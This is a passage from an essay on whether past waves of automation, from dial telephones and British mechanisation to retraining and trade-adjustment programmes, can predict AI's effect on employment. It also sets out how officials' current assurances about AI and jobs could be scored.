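|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | −5.0 | +1.0 | −4.1 | +7.4 |
| 21–25 | −7.4 | +0.5 | −2.6 | +12.5 |
| 26 and over | −13.9 | +1.7 | −6.6 | +9.0 |

The oldest group suffered most. These women were the most likely to have made a career of the switchboard, and about half of those who lost their jobs stopped working altogether. Few operators of any age found other work in the telephone industry. The effects on employment for the two younger groups are small enough that they may be partly due to chance, and most of these women would have left work for marriage within ten years anyway. This turnover also dilutes every figure in the table, because the sample includes women who had quit before the machines arrived. Women still working as operators at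 the time of the change probably did worse than the estimates suggest.

A US Labor Department survey published in 1933 covered 78 operators in two cities who had lost their jobs to dial service. A year later, the telephone company had taken back 18, and 33 had jobs elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and restaurants. The other 27 had no job. Many of those who found work had been unemployed first and were earning less.

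Young women who entered the labour market afterwards fared quite differently. The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city changed over, which removed jobs held by about 0.7 percent of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25. Yet the share of that group in work barely moved, and more of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that these women had pushed other people out of those jobs. Much of the secretarial growth was in industries that had not employed secretaries before.

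This favorable result has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, so it does not quite rule out that none of the lost jobs came back. The wage data are too limited to rule out a 10 percent change in either direction. The youngest entrants, aged 16 to 20, ended up in occupations that paid about 2 percent less. Jobs recovered less in manufacturing cities and in places where the Great Depression had weakened demand.

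If an official had promised in 1920 that dial telephones would not reduce young women's employment, the promise would have proved true, but a promise that the operators would get equally good jobs would have proved false. Which promise seems to have come true depends on which workers are averaged together. Women over 25 made up only 13 percent of the incumbent operators in the sample, so averaging across all ages gives a fall in employment of about 4 points and hides a fall of about 7 points among these older women, who had the most to lose. Including the much larger number of new entrants in the average would make the loss disappear.

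### Slow wages in early industrial Britain

New entrants do not always do as well. Vickers and Ziebarth write that British real wages (wages adjusted for prices) did not rise until perhaps the middle of the nineteenth century, "a lifetime after the 'revolution' had begun". They rely on the economic historian Charles Feinstein, who calculated in 1998 that the average working-class family's living standards rose by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Robert Allen has called the period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers in 1845. By Allen's figures, output per worker grew by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew by 12 percent.

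Other historians think the pause was much shorter. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850, and Gregory Clark's wage series also rises earlier and faster than Feinstein's. Historians disagree mostly about prices. There was no official price index in 1800, so each historian has to decide how much a family spent on bread, rent and clothing. Cotton cloth became cheaper, so giving it more weight makes the later years look better. Wages lagged for about forty years on the optimistic estimates and about seventy on the pessimistic ones. Vickers and Ziebarth point out that even where pay rose, people were working longer hours, often in dangerous factories and unhealthy cities.

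None of these series shows that machines held wages down. Britain was at war with France for most of 1793 to 1815, which made food expensive, and its population doubled between 1801 and 1851. Without factories, wages might have fallen. The evidence about particular trades is much clearer. Britain had about 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820 and about 43,000 in 1850, and their earnings collapsed long before most of them left the trade. A national average that rose modestly across those years would not show their losses.

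Displaced workers got help from the Poor Law, a system of parish relief dating from about 1600. Parliament had designed it for people hit by bad harvests, and Vickers and Ziebarth observe that it ended up supporting people displaced by machines. In 1834, in the middle of the weavers' decline, Parliament made relief much harder to get.

### What became of the commission's proposals

The 1966 commission thought enough spending would settle how many Americans had jobs, but that displaced workers would need more than that. It proposed that the government hire people whom no one else would, starting with 500,000 jobs at a cost of about $2 billion. It estimated that hospitals, schools, parks and other public services could use 5.3 million such workers. It also wanted Congress to study a minimum income for every family, at a cost of anywhere from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year depending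 on the level. This is what followed:

| Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Public jobs as a last resort | Congress funded public jobs from 1971. They peaked at about 750,000 in 1978, and Congress ended them in 1981. |
| Income floor for all families | The House passed President Nixon's version in 1970 and the Senate did not. Congress created a floor for old, blind and disabled people in 1972, and a tax credit for low-paid workers in 1975. |
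| Permanent relocation aid | Congress never offered it to displaced workers in general. Workers who lost jobs to imports could claim it. |
| National computerised job matching | The Labor Department opened a computerised job bank in Baltimore in 1968 and ran a national one online from 1995 to 2007. |
| A federal employment service | The states still run it. |
| Federal standards for unemployment benefits | Congress extended coverage, and lengthened benefits in recessions, but the states still set the amounts. |
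| Insurance for private pensions | Congress created it in 1974. |

Pension insurance was the clearest success. The job bank existed, but a list of vacancies does little for a miner whose county has none. Congress never fully enacted the two most ambitious proposals, the job guarantee and the income floor.

The commission promised a smooth adjustment only "given adequate public policies", so the claim cannot be scored as stated. Without that condition, it failed, because most of the help listed in the 1966 report never came. Many displaced workers ended up on disability insurance instead. Vickers and Ziebarth describe the program's growth as one of the most important American responses to the loss of factory jobs, although Congress had not designed it for that purpose.

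### Did retraining pay?

Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act in 1962, largely out of concern for skilled workers displaced by automation. Unemployment then fell, and the programme turned increasingly to young and poor people who had never held a steady job. By 1966 the commission was confident that the economic returns on this training were "large enough to pay for the investment".

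The evidence that retraining restored displaced workers' earnings was weak. Trainees tend to enrol after a bad year, and their earnings would often have recovered without training, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of the course. Orley Ashenfelter, who identified the problem in 1978, used Social Security records to compare people who trained in 1964 with a sample of other workers. Men gained between $150 and $500 a year at first, and about half as much five years later. Women gained between $300 and $600 a year, and their gains lasted. These gains were worthwhile but would have replaced only a fraction of what a miner lost.

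Later evaluations chose by lottery who could enter a programme, so that the people who got a place and those who did not were similar on average. In the late 1980s researchers held such a lottery among about 20,000 applicants to a programme for poor people under the Job Training Partnership Act. Over 30 months, adult women who got a place earned about 10 percent more than those who did not, and men about 5 percent more, while young people gained nothing.

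A larger trial, from 2011, covered nearly 36,000 people, including laid-off workers, under the Workforce Investment Act that replaced it. Some could get only basic services, such as job listings. Others also got individual help from staff, and a third group could get money for training as well. Individual help raised earnings over 30 months by 7 to 20 percent, depending on the data used. Access to training money did not measurably raise earnings further. Many people in the other groups found training elsewhere, though, so the trial measures the effect of offering this funding better than the effect of training itself.

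Even good training is usually too small to make up for a displaced worker's lost earnings. Suppose a worker who earned $40,000 a year now earns $10,000 less. If training yields 10 percent of its cost each year, about the same return as a year of schooling, restoring the old income would take $100,000 of training. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan concluded in 2005 that federal programmes had too little money to offset a significant part of displaced workers' long-term losses.

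### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The longest-running American attempt to keep the promise, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), covered workers who lost their jobs to imports but not those replaced by machines. TAA began in 1962. *Costs and Benefits of Trade Adjustment Assistance* (Aho and Bayard, 1984) describes it as part of a bargain that secured union support for tariff cuts. President Kennedy said that people injured by foreign competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact".

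For more than six years, workers who lost their jobs to trade received none of the help Kennedy had promised. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, reports that officials approved none of the first 26 applications, because Congress had tightened the rules and the tariff commission read them even more strictly. Workers had to show that a trade agreement was the major cause of their layoff. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and officials certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. President Reagan's administration then cut the approval rate from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in the following two years.

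Even at its most generous, the programme reached few people. Competition from China may have eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. By comparison, Leibenluft notes, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year between 2004 and 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. According to *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012), about half of eligible workers received a significant service, about half of those received training, and 37 percent of trainees found a job in the field they had trained for. Together, these rates imply that roughly nine in every hundred eligible workers received training and found a job in that field.

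The two best studies disagree about whether TAA helped the people it reached. D'Amico and Schochet's evaluation, funded by the Labor Department, compared participants with similar unemployed workers who were not eligible. Participants earned much less for two years, mainly because they were in classrooms. By the fourth year they were earning either about the same as the comparison group or $3,300 less, depending on whether the group included everyone who had claimed unemployment benefit or only people who had used it up. Younger participants and those who trained had mostly caught up, but older participants and those who took the income support without training had not. The evaluation estimated the loss to society at $53,802 per participant, including the cost of the services.

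The Labor Department assigned each plant's application to an investigator, and some investigators approved far more applications than others. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2018) used Census Bureau records on 300,000 people to compare similar workers whose applications happened to go to lenient or strict investigators. Approved workers earned $50,000 more over ten years, after giving up about $10,000 while they trained. The advantage was largest at the start and had vanished by the tenth year.

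Hyman found large gains in the same years in which D'Amico and Schochet found losses, so a longer follow-up cannot explain the disagreement. Timing probably explains part of it, because D'Amico and Schochet's trainees finished their courses in the recession of 2007–09, when the comparison group was already back at work. Another part may be that people who lose jobs to imports have worse prospects than other unemployed people with similar records, which would make the programme seem worse than it was. Hyman's comparison avoids that problem and deserves more weight, though it measures the effect only for borderline cases that a stricter investigator would have turned down. Even a gain of $50,000 would restore only about half of what the worker in the earlier example loses over ten years.

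Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) lapse in 2022, and only workers approved before then still receive anything. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Unemployment Benefits and Allowances* shows the program's funding falling from $790 million in 2017 to $47 million in 2026. In March, some House Democrats introduced the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) to change that.

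### Help that worked

The strongest results come from sector-based training, in which a programme works with employers in one industry, such as health care or computer support, to train people for jobs those employers need to fill. Lawrence Katz, Jonathan Roth and colleagues (2022) reviewed lottery-based trials of such programmes and found earnings gains of 12 to 34 percent. Community groups in San Antonio set up one of them, Project QUEST, after Levi Strauss closed a clothing factory there in 1990. Nine years after the lottery, people who won a place were still earning about $5,000 a year more than those who did not.

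These programmes screen applicants for motivation and basic skills and turn many away. Most of their students are low-paid workers moving into better-paid jobs, so the trials do not show that a 55-year-old steelworker could recover a lost wage through them. The closest evidence for displaced workers comes from community colleges in Washington State, where Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found in 2005 that a year of classes raised long-term earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women. Technical, mathematical and science courses accounted for most of the gain. The students had chosen to enrol, so some of the gain may reflect differences between them and the workers who did not.

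Older workers may do better with wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when a new job pays less than the old one. TAA offered up to $10,000 of it to people over 50. Leibenluft describes a study by Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive that compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified were 8 to 17 percent more likely to have a job in the first two years, and earned $18,000 more over four years. Wage insurance returned more to the government than it cost. It addresses lower pay directly, while retraining does so only if the course succeeds.

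Unions and employers have also made their own arrangements before the machines arrived. In 1960 the West Coast dockers' union let shipping companies mechanise cargo handling. In return, the companies promised not to lay off any registered docker because of the new methods. They also paid $29 million over five and a half years into funds that guaranteed registered dockers a minimum income and paid older men to retire. Trade grew so fast that the companies never had to use the income guarantee, which makes it hard to tell how well it would have worked in a slump.

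A similar bargain failed many coal miners. The United Mine Workers accepted mechanisation in exchange for high wages and a welfare fund, which the mining companies paid into for each ton of coal they mined. Miners who kept their jobs benefited, but by 1964 coal mines employed fewer than a third as many people as in 1947, and from 1960 the fund withdrew medical cover from miners who had been out of work for more than a year. The commission thought collective bargaining was an excellent way to manage change but admitted that it had sometimes failed "spectacularly". The dockers' agreement was also limited, protecting registered men but giving nothing to the casual workers who filled in on busy days.

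## Judging how far the record applies to AI

Officials who say that AI will not cause mass unemployment usually add that earlier machines did not cause it either. That argument holds only if there are enough past cases to support a forecast and AI resembles them. National employment recovered or kept growing in all three periods scored so far, so a generous scorer could count all three as cases of "no lasting technological unemployment".

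### What three cases can support

In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of an event from a few trials. The estimated chance of a failure is the number of past failures plus one, divided by the number of cases plus two. After three cases without a failure, this gives (0 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or a 1 in 5 chance that the next case fails. The rule assumes that the forecaster considered every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely before seeing any cases. Three successes make low rates more plausible than high ones, so each failure rate f is weighted in proportion to (1 − f)³. The weighted average is 20 percent.

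Three successes are too few to rule out a high failure rate. If new machines caused lasting mass unemployment half the time, three successes in a row would still happen one time in eight. Statisticians usually exclude a rate only if it would produce such a good record less than 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − f)³ = 0.05 gives f = 0.63, so by that standard the true failure rate could be as high as 63 percent. Bringing that upper limit below 5 percent would take 59 successes in a row.

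| How the scorer counts the past | Chance that the next case fails (Laplace's rule) | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent successes | 8% | 26% |
| Three independent successes | 20% | 63% |
| Three cases, one of them a failure | 40% | 86% |
| One independent success | 33% | 95% |

Both calculations treat the cases as independent, but the three periods are far from independent. They cover many of the same countries, and their machines were successive generations of the computer. In all three, people could also do a great deal of useful mental work that no machine could do. If that explains all three successes, they are closer to one observation than to three, and they give no evidence about what happens when it is no longer true.

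Some scorers would also dispute the successes. French unemployment rose by about a million between 1978 and 1985, and although computers were probably not the main cause, nobody can rule out that they contributed. Between 2013 and 2020, driverless trucks and the other machines people feared barely arrived, so the jobs figures are better evidence of whether forecasters got the timing right than of how the economy responds to such machines.

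Adding older cases does not solve the problem. A list of ten would have to include the Industrial Revolution, when wages lagged for decades, and the 1930s, when economists disagreed about whether machines were to blame for unemployment. Older machines also resemble AI less. The 1 in 5 estimate depends on the starting assumption. A common alternative, which gives more weight to failure rates near 0 and 100 percent, produces 1 in 8 from the same three successes.

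Using the rule of succession, Laplace calculated the odds that the sun would rise the next day as more than 1.8 million to one in favour. He added that the odds were far higher for anyone who understood the regular pattern of days and seasons. The rule suits a forecaster who knows only how often something has happened before. Economists know a fair amount about why employment recovered after earlier waves of automation, so they can ask whether those reasons still apply to AI.

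### What historians say about economists' forecasts

Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth reviewed economists' predictions about machines since the 1760s and concluded that forecasts of widespread technological unemployment were mostly wrong. They found no evidence of it on a large scale even during the Industrial Revolution, when workers complained more about long hours than about a lack of work. In a summary for the LSE's business blog, they explain that forecasters often consider only new ways of making existing goods and overlook new products and the jobs that come with them. For example, a handloom weaver's child could become a telegraph operator, a job that did not exist when the weaver was young.

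Pessimists kept making the same mistake. In 1935 the American labour economist Ewan Clague expected machines to displace workers faster than industry could reabsorb them, until "age and death" removed the surplus of older workers. Employment was growing when Clague ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics from 1946 to 1965. In *The End of Work* (1995), the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly cited a union leader who thought that within thirty years as little as 2 percent of the world's workforce might be able to produce everything people needed. By 2025 that forecast had proved far off.

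Optimists made mistakes too. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that improvements in production seldom if ever hurt workers as a class, even temporarily, but by many estimates, British wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect gains in productivity.

The many failed warnings are a good reason to distrust the next one, especially if it leaves out new products. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the historians attribute the failures partly to how little the machines could do. Early industrial machinery replaced strength and dexterity but could not read, compare or reason. In 2015 Mokyr and his co-authors called it "frighteningly plausible" that AI and robotics would turn out differently, although they still considered permanent mass unemployment highly unlikely.

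Wassily Leontief had drawn that distinction much earlier. According to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he wrote in 1982 that past experience was no longer a "reliable guide", because computers were taking over mental tasks. American unemployment was then above 10 percent, but it was far lower for most of the next four decades.

### Choosing the reference class

Predicting AI's effect on jobs from the record depends on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases treated as similar enough to AI to predict it. The record is reassuring about total employment if AI belongs with steam engines, electric motors and office computers. It is less reassuring if AI belongs with machines that could do almost everything a particular kind of worker did, of which the best-known example is the engine that replaced the horse.

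*Why They Disagree* (2025) splits the arguments of people who debate AI into their premises. It found eight speakers who reasoned from history in much the same way. They argued that past technology destroyed some jobs and created others, that people keep inventing new kinds of work, and that AI will follow the same pattern, so new jobs will make up for the losses. The history supports the claim about the past well, but it can't establish that AI will follow the pattern. *AI and the Economy* (2026) covers the same history and leaves that question open. The answer depends on how general AI is, how fast it spreads, and whether people keep the work that machines don't take over and the new work that machines create.

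People have often mistaken narrow machines for general ones. In 1964, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution thought computers already gave the economy almost unlimited capacity, but computers then could only follow rules a programmer had written. AI systems learn from examples, so they don't have that limit. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) notes that machine learning affects different occupations from earlier waves of automation and warns against false analogies with them. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*, a reply to Mokyr and his co-authors, points out that earlier machines replaced physical work, while the new ones replace mental work.

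AI's abilities are still uneven. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, says that by February 2026 leading systems could write code and answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in long tasks. An employer can't hand a whole job to a system that fails at one essential part of it, which is a strong reason to expect AI to affect jobs as earlier automation did while these gaps last.

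### Judgement and research

Most lists of what machines can't do include having new ideas. Leontief, who expected computers to take over most other mental work, thought in 1983 that creative imagination was the only faculty machines seemed unable to replace. In 2015 Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that people were still better than computers at coming up with useful ideas in most fields and at working out how to reach a goal. They expected machines to be unable to do many valuable things for at least the next decade.

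That decade is over, and machines have taken on some of this work. Bengio and colleagues report that leading AI systems got gold-medal results on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. They also report that scientists already use AI in their research.

These results weaken an argument that earlier assurances could rely on, that workers could always move up to jobs needing more judgement. They do not show that AI can do a nurse's or a plumber's job, and Olympiad problems, which have definite answers, are easier to automate than most managerial work.

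### How fast AI improves and spreads

The 1966 commission based its reassuring ten-year forecast on studies showing that inventions spread slowly. Tractors also spread slowly. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

Bengio and colleagues report that people took up AI faster than the personal computer, and that at least 700 million were using leading systems every week by early 2026. But using a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company, and only reorganisation removes many jobs. Banks, for example, were still hiring tellers forty years after the first cash machine.

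The systems are also improving quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By December, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a looser standard than "reliably", so comparing the two figures doesn't give an exact rate of progress, but the February figure is clearly out of date.

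Bengio and colleagues thought that AI progress up to 2030 could stall (perhaps for lack of data or energy), continue at its recent rate, or accelerate sharply if AI began to speed up AI research. That acceleration would give workers and governments much less time to adjust than they had with earlier machines.

Software is also easier to copy than factories or roads, and this could affect wages more than the speed of adoption does. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace a person in every task, including physical work. In Barnett's model, output is A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ, where L is labour, K is buildings and equipment, and A is the level of technology. The wage equals the extra output from one more worker, a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ.

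Suppose labour's exponent a is two-thirds and capital's exponent b is one-third, and AI systems multiply the supply of labour by eight while equipment (K) and productivity (A) stay the same. The wage then falls by half, because 8 to the power of −⅓ is ½. Either eight times as much equipment or a doubling of productivity would restore it. AI could help with both, so Barnett thinks wages may rise for years before shortages of land and energy push them down. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below what a person needs to live on within 20 years. That estimate depends on AGI arriving, and the history of looms and bank tellers can't show whether it will.

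### Bottlenecks and new tasks

When machines took over part of a job, the remaining part usually became more valuable, as it did for tellers who moved from counting cash to selling loans. Suppose a product takes ten hours of work, one hour for each of ten tasks, and machines take over nine of them. Each product now takes one hour of work, so the firm needs more workers if customers buy more than ten times as many. If a machine then takes over the tenth task, the firm needs no workers. Employment can rise at every step until the last, so we can't conclude from job growth before then that the last task won't be automated.

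New tasks are the other reason that work came back. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, as *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) summarises it, new tasks raise the demand for labour because people have an advantage over machines in doing them. People nearly always had that advantage when machines could do only what engineers had designed them to do. A factory that bought looms needed mechanics and supervisors, and the looms could do neither job. An AI system that can learn a new task from a description might do it from the first day. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) predicts that people, AI agents and robots will divide tasks among them and that most occupations will not disappear, but that leaves open how large the human share will be.

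Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought the strongest protection for human work was that customers want other people for some things, such as plays, sport, teaching and therapy. Better AI does not necessarily weaken that preference, but they doubted that such work would employ everybody in the long run.

### The comparison with horses

Leontief used horses and tractors as an example in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), an article that grew out of testimony to Congress. He explained the comparison more fully in a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus reprinted in 2015. He argued there that economists had no more reason to assume a displaced worker would find a job in another industry than to assume displaced horses would find other productive work. Wage cuts could delay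 the adoption of machines, just as smaller oat rations could have delayed the switch to tractors. But tractors kept improving, and neither rations nor wages can fall without limit.

Horses had stayed in demand through earlier waves of technology. After about 1750, a horse towing a canal boat could move 50 times as much as a horse pulling a cart, yet demand for horses in England did not fall. Railways ended nearly all the coach services that competed with them, and the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still needed horses to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In the United States, the telegraph put the Pony Express out of business, but the number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million.

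A forecaster in 1900 who counted canals, railways and the telegraph as three technologies that had not displaced horses would have got the same answer from Laplace's rule, a 1 in 5 chance that the next one would. A tractor manufacturer's 1915 sales booklet promised that farmers would always need some horses for "the light jobs". By 1960 the United States had about 3 million horses, because engines could do nearly all the work that canals and railways had left to horses.

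Horses are a vivid example partly because everyone knows that engines replaced them, and a case chosen for its outcome is a poor basis for estimating odds. When engines replaced human muscle, workers moved to jobs that used their minds, which horses could not do, and Leontief himself credited this move for two centuries of rising wages. The comparison is therefore only as strong as the evidence that AI can do mental work too. That evidence was weak in 1983 and is much stronger now.

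Brynjolfsson and McAfee list other differences. People can own machines, vote and revolt. Alaska pays each resident a yearly share of a fund built from oil revenue ($1,884 in 2014), and a government could do the same with the profits from AI. These differences could protect people's incomes without protecting their jobs, so they would not make an assurance about employment come true.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

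Mokyr and his co-authors base part of their optimism on comparative advantage, the principle that everyone should do the work that requires them to give up the least other output. A worker can have a comparative advantage in a task even if a machine is better at it, so there is always something useful for the worker to do.

The essay on horse employment tests this with the example of a farm. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs. The horse gives up only 5, so it has a comparative advantage in ploughing. If the farmer has 3 acres to plough and lets the horse do one of them, the tractor can haul 10 more ton-miles for paying customers.

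Suppose hauling pays 6 cents a ton-mile and a horse hauls 10 ton-miles a day, bringing in 60 cents. The farmer keeps the horse if its feed and stable cost 40 cents a day and sells it if they cost 80. A person in the horse's position could find work at any wage up to 60 cents a day, but could not live on that if food and rent cost 80. If more tractors push the price of hauling down to 3 cents, the highest wage falls to 30 cents, even though the comparative advantage has not changed.

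Some wages are already too low to live on. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. A critic in the discussion of *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* mentions that about a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet today, although comparative advantage applies to them too.

The economist Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, 2024, reposted with clarifications in 2026) gives the best defence of the principle. Suppose a fixed amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by treating a patient for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, while a human doctor produces $200 by treating the patient for the same hour. If computing power is scarce, it should go to engineering and the human should treat the patient, for a total of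 $2,200. Smith expects people to find ever more valuable uses for computing power as AI makes society richer, keeping its price high enough to leave well-paid work for people.

The argument depends on computing power being scarce. If anyone could buy the same amount again for $300, a patient would gain $700 from seeing the AI and at most $200 from seeing the human doctor, even if the doctor worked for free. Smith replies that chip factories are expensive and slow to build, and cites a rule of thumb that the cost of building one doubles every four years.

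Smith also concedes that AI and people compete for energy and land, as cars and horses competed for space in cities. If data centres bid up the price of power and food far enough, people could have jobs and still be poor. Smith therefore favours some legal limit on how much energy and land data centres can use. The reassuring argument from comparative advantage thus depends on policy, and governments have a poor record of delivering the policies that their assurances relied on.

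### Evidence that would show a break

Each reason for expecting continuity suggests something to measure.

| What happened in earlier waves | What would show that AI is different |
|---|---|
| Output per hour in the American private economy grew by about 3 percent a year at most for long periods, while employment rose | Output per hour grows much faster than that for several years, while the share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs falls outside a recession |
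| Many displaced workers moved to other occupations | Hiring and pay fall in the occupations they move to as well as the ones they leave |
| New firms and products needed many new workers | New firms grow large with very few staff, in most industries |
| People kept the tasks that machines could not do | Firms stop using people for final checks and decisions, and customers do not mind |

Any single measure can mislead. Output per hour rises whether machines help workers or replace them. Leontief's example was a telephone exchange that handles the same number of calls with fewer and fewer operators, so output per operator rises until the last one leaves and it becomes infinite. A scorer therefore has to look at pay and employment together. Recessions and changes in immigration can also reduce hiring, so the scorer should choose the years and thresholds before seeing the figures.

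Good news should change a forecaster's mind less than bad news. Suppose a forecaster starts with Laplace's 20 percent chance that AI will cause lasting mass unemployment. Five more years of high employment might be 90 percent likely if AI follows the old pattern, and 60 percent likely if AI helps workers for a while and then breaks the pattern. Those five years would lower the chance of a break only to 14 percent. Suppose instead that all four signs in the table appeared together, which might be 2 percent likely under the old pattern and 40 percent likely under a break. The chance of a break would then rise from 20 to 83 percent. These likelihoods are invented, but the imbalance would remain under any assumptions in which AI helps workers for some years before it replaces them.

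## Putting today's assurances about AI into a form that can be scored

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the Trump administration said AI would improve Americans' lives "by complementing their work—not replacing it". It gave no date or measure for this claim and didn't say which workers it covered. The plan also told the Labor Department to fund rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI, so the administration evidently expected some replacement. Anyone who wants to score the claim in 2030 needs to decide now what evidence would count against it.

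### What officials and their critics have said

Official statements elsewhere are no easier to check. The table lists several of them alongside warnings from two senators and the head of an AI company.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | What a scorer can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Feb 2025 | US Vice President J. D. Vance | AI "will never replace human beings" | Taken literally, one replaced worker disproves it |
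| 11 Feb 2025 | Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi | "work does not disappear due to technology" | A claim about the past |
| 11 Feb 2025 | European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen | AI will "boost our competitiveness" | Nothing about jobs |
| 23 July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | AI will complement work and not replace it | Several things, once somebody picks a measure and a date |
| January 2026 | UK Technology Secretary Liz Kendall | AI will remove some jobs and create others | Almost nothing, since it fits nearly any outcome |
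| 23 June 2026 | President Trump, asked whether AI could cost truckers their jobs | "Right now, they're not" | Truckers' jobs on that date |
| May 2025 | Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent in one to five years | Both figures, by May 2030 |
| October 2025 | Staff of Senator Bernie Sanders | AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs in ten years | The total, by October 2035 |
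| Late 2025 | Senator Mark Warner | Unemployment among recent graduates could reach 25 percent in two to three years | The rate, by the end of 2028 |

The warnings have numbers and deadlines, but most of the assurances have neither. If a scorer keeps only the statements that can be proved wrong, nearly all the failures will be warnings, and officials will look more accurate than they were. The scorer therefore has to set dates for checking the assurances, and five and ten years after each statement will do. The warnings are also hard to score, because all three speakers said "could" and none gave a probability.

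Amodei's warning has changed in the retelling. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, give it as it appears in the table. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), gives it as the loss of half of white-collar jobs and 20 percent unemployment, with no date. Amodei was referring to entry-level jobs, which are a small part of white-collar work, so scoring the SIEPR version would test a much bolder claim than he made.

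Sanders's staff got their figure by asking ChatGPT how much of each occupation's work it could do, so the figure is an exposure estimate, though they presented it as a forecast. It is also unstable. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had language models rate nearly 19,000 pairs of occupations and tasks. Changing only the setting that controls how random a model's answers are altered more than 20 percent of the ratings. When the models also had news reports and research abstracts about what AI can do, the same change altered fewer than 1.6 percent.

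Officials in the same administration have not always agreed. In January 2026, the president's Council of Economic Advisers compared AI with the Industrial Revolution in a paper mostly about investment and growth. But in November 2025, Kevin Hassett, then director of the White House's National Economic Council, had said the labour market might go quiet for a while because AI was making workers so productive that firms didn't need to hire new graduates. If Hassett was right, AI complements existing workers but replaces some of the people firms would otherwise have hired.

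### Four tests of augmentation

An employer can augment every current worker and still end up with far fewer workers. Suppose an accounting firm has 100 accountants. Ten leave each year, and the firm normally hires ten graduates to replace them. AI lets the accountants work faster, so the firm starts hiring only two graduates a year. Nobody loses a job, but after five years the firm has 60 accountants.

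Whether AI has augmented accounting therefore depends on where the scorer looks:

- **Tasks:** do the people who use AI keep their work, do it faster or better, and put the time they save into something else?
- **Hiring:** do employers take on as many newcomers as before?
- **Occupations:** does the number of people in the occupation hold up?
- **Wages:** does pay keep pace with pay elsewhere?

The accounting firm passes on tasks, fails on hiring in the first year, and fails on occupations only once enough people have left. The result on wages is uncertain. The 60 who remain might earn more because they produce more, or less because other accountants are competing for fewer jobs. An occupation can pass on hiring and fail on wages if AI lets people with less training do the job and employers hire many of them at lower pay.

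Usage data from AI companies covers only tasks, not jobs. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude, its AI system, into "automative" ones, where the person hands over a task, and "augmentative" ones, where the person works through it with Claude. In February 2025 it classed 57 percent of conversations as augmentative, and that September it reported that about 77 percent of businesses' use through its programming interface was automative. Both figures cover only Anthropic's customers, and Claude does the sorting. Even purely augmentative use may be what lets the accounting firm manage with two graduates.

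Economists can now apply the tests to their own profession. Jason Furman chaired the Council of Economic Advisers when it published its reassuring 2016 report on automation. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), he now estimates that about ten people using AI could handle much of the Council's analytical work.

### Payroll records of young workers

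The most detailed evidence on hiring comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

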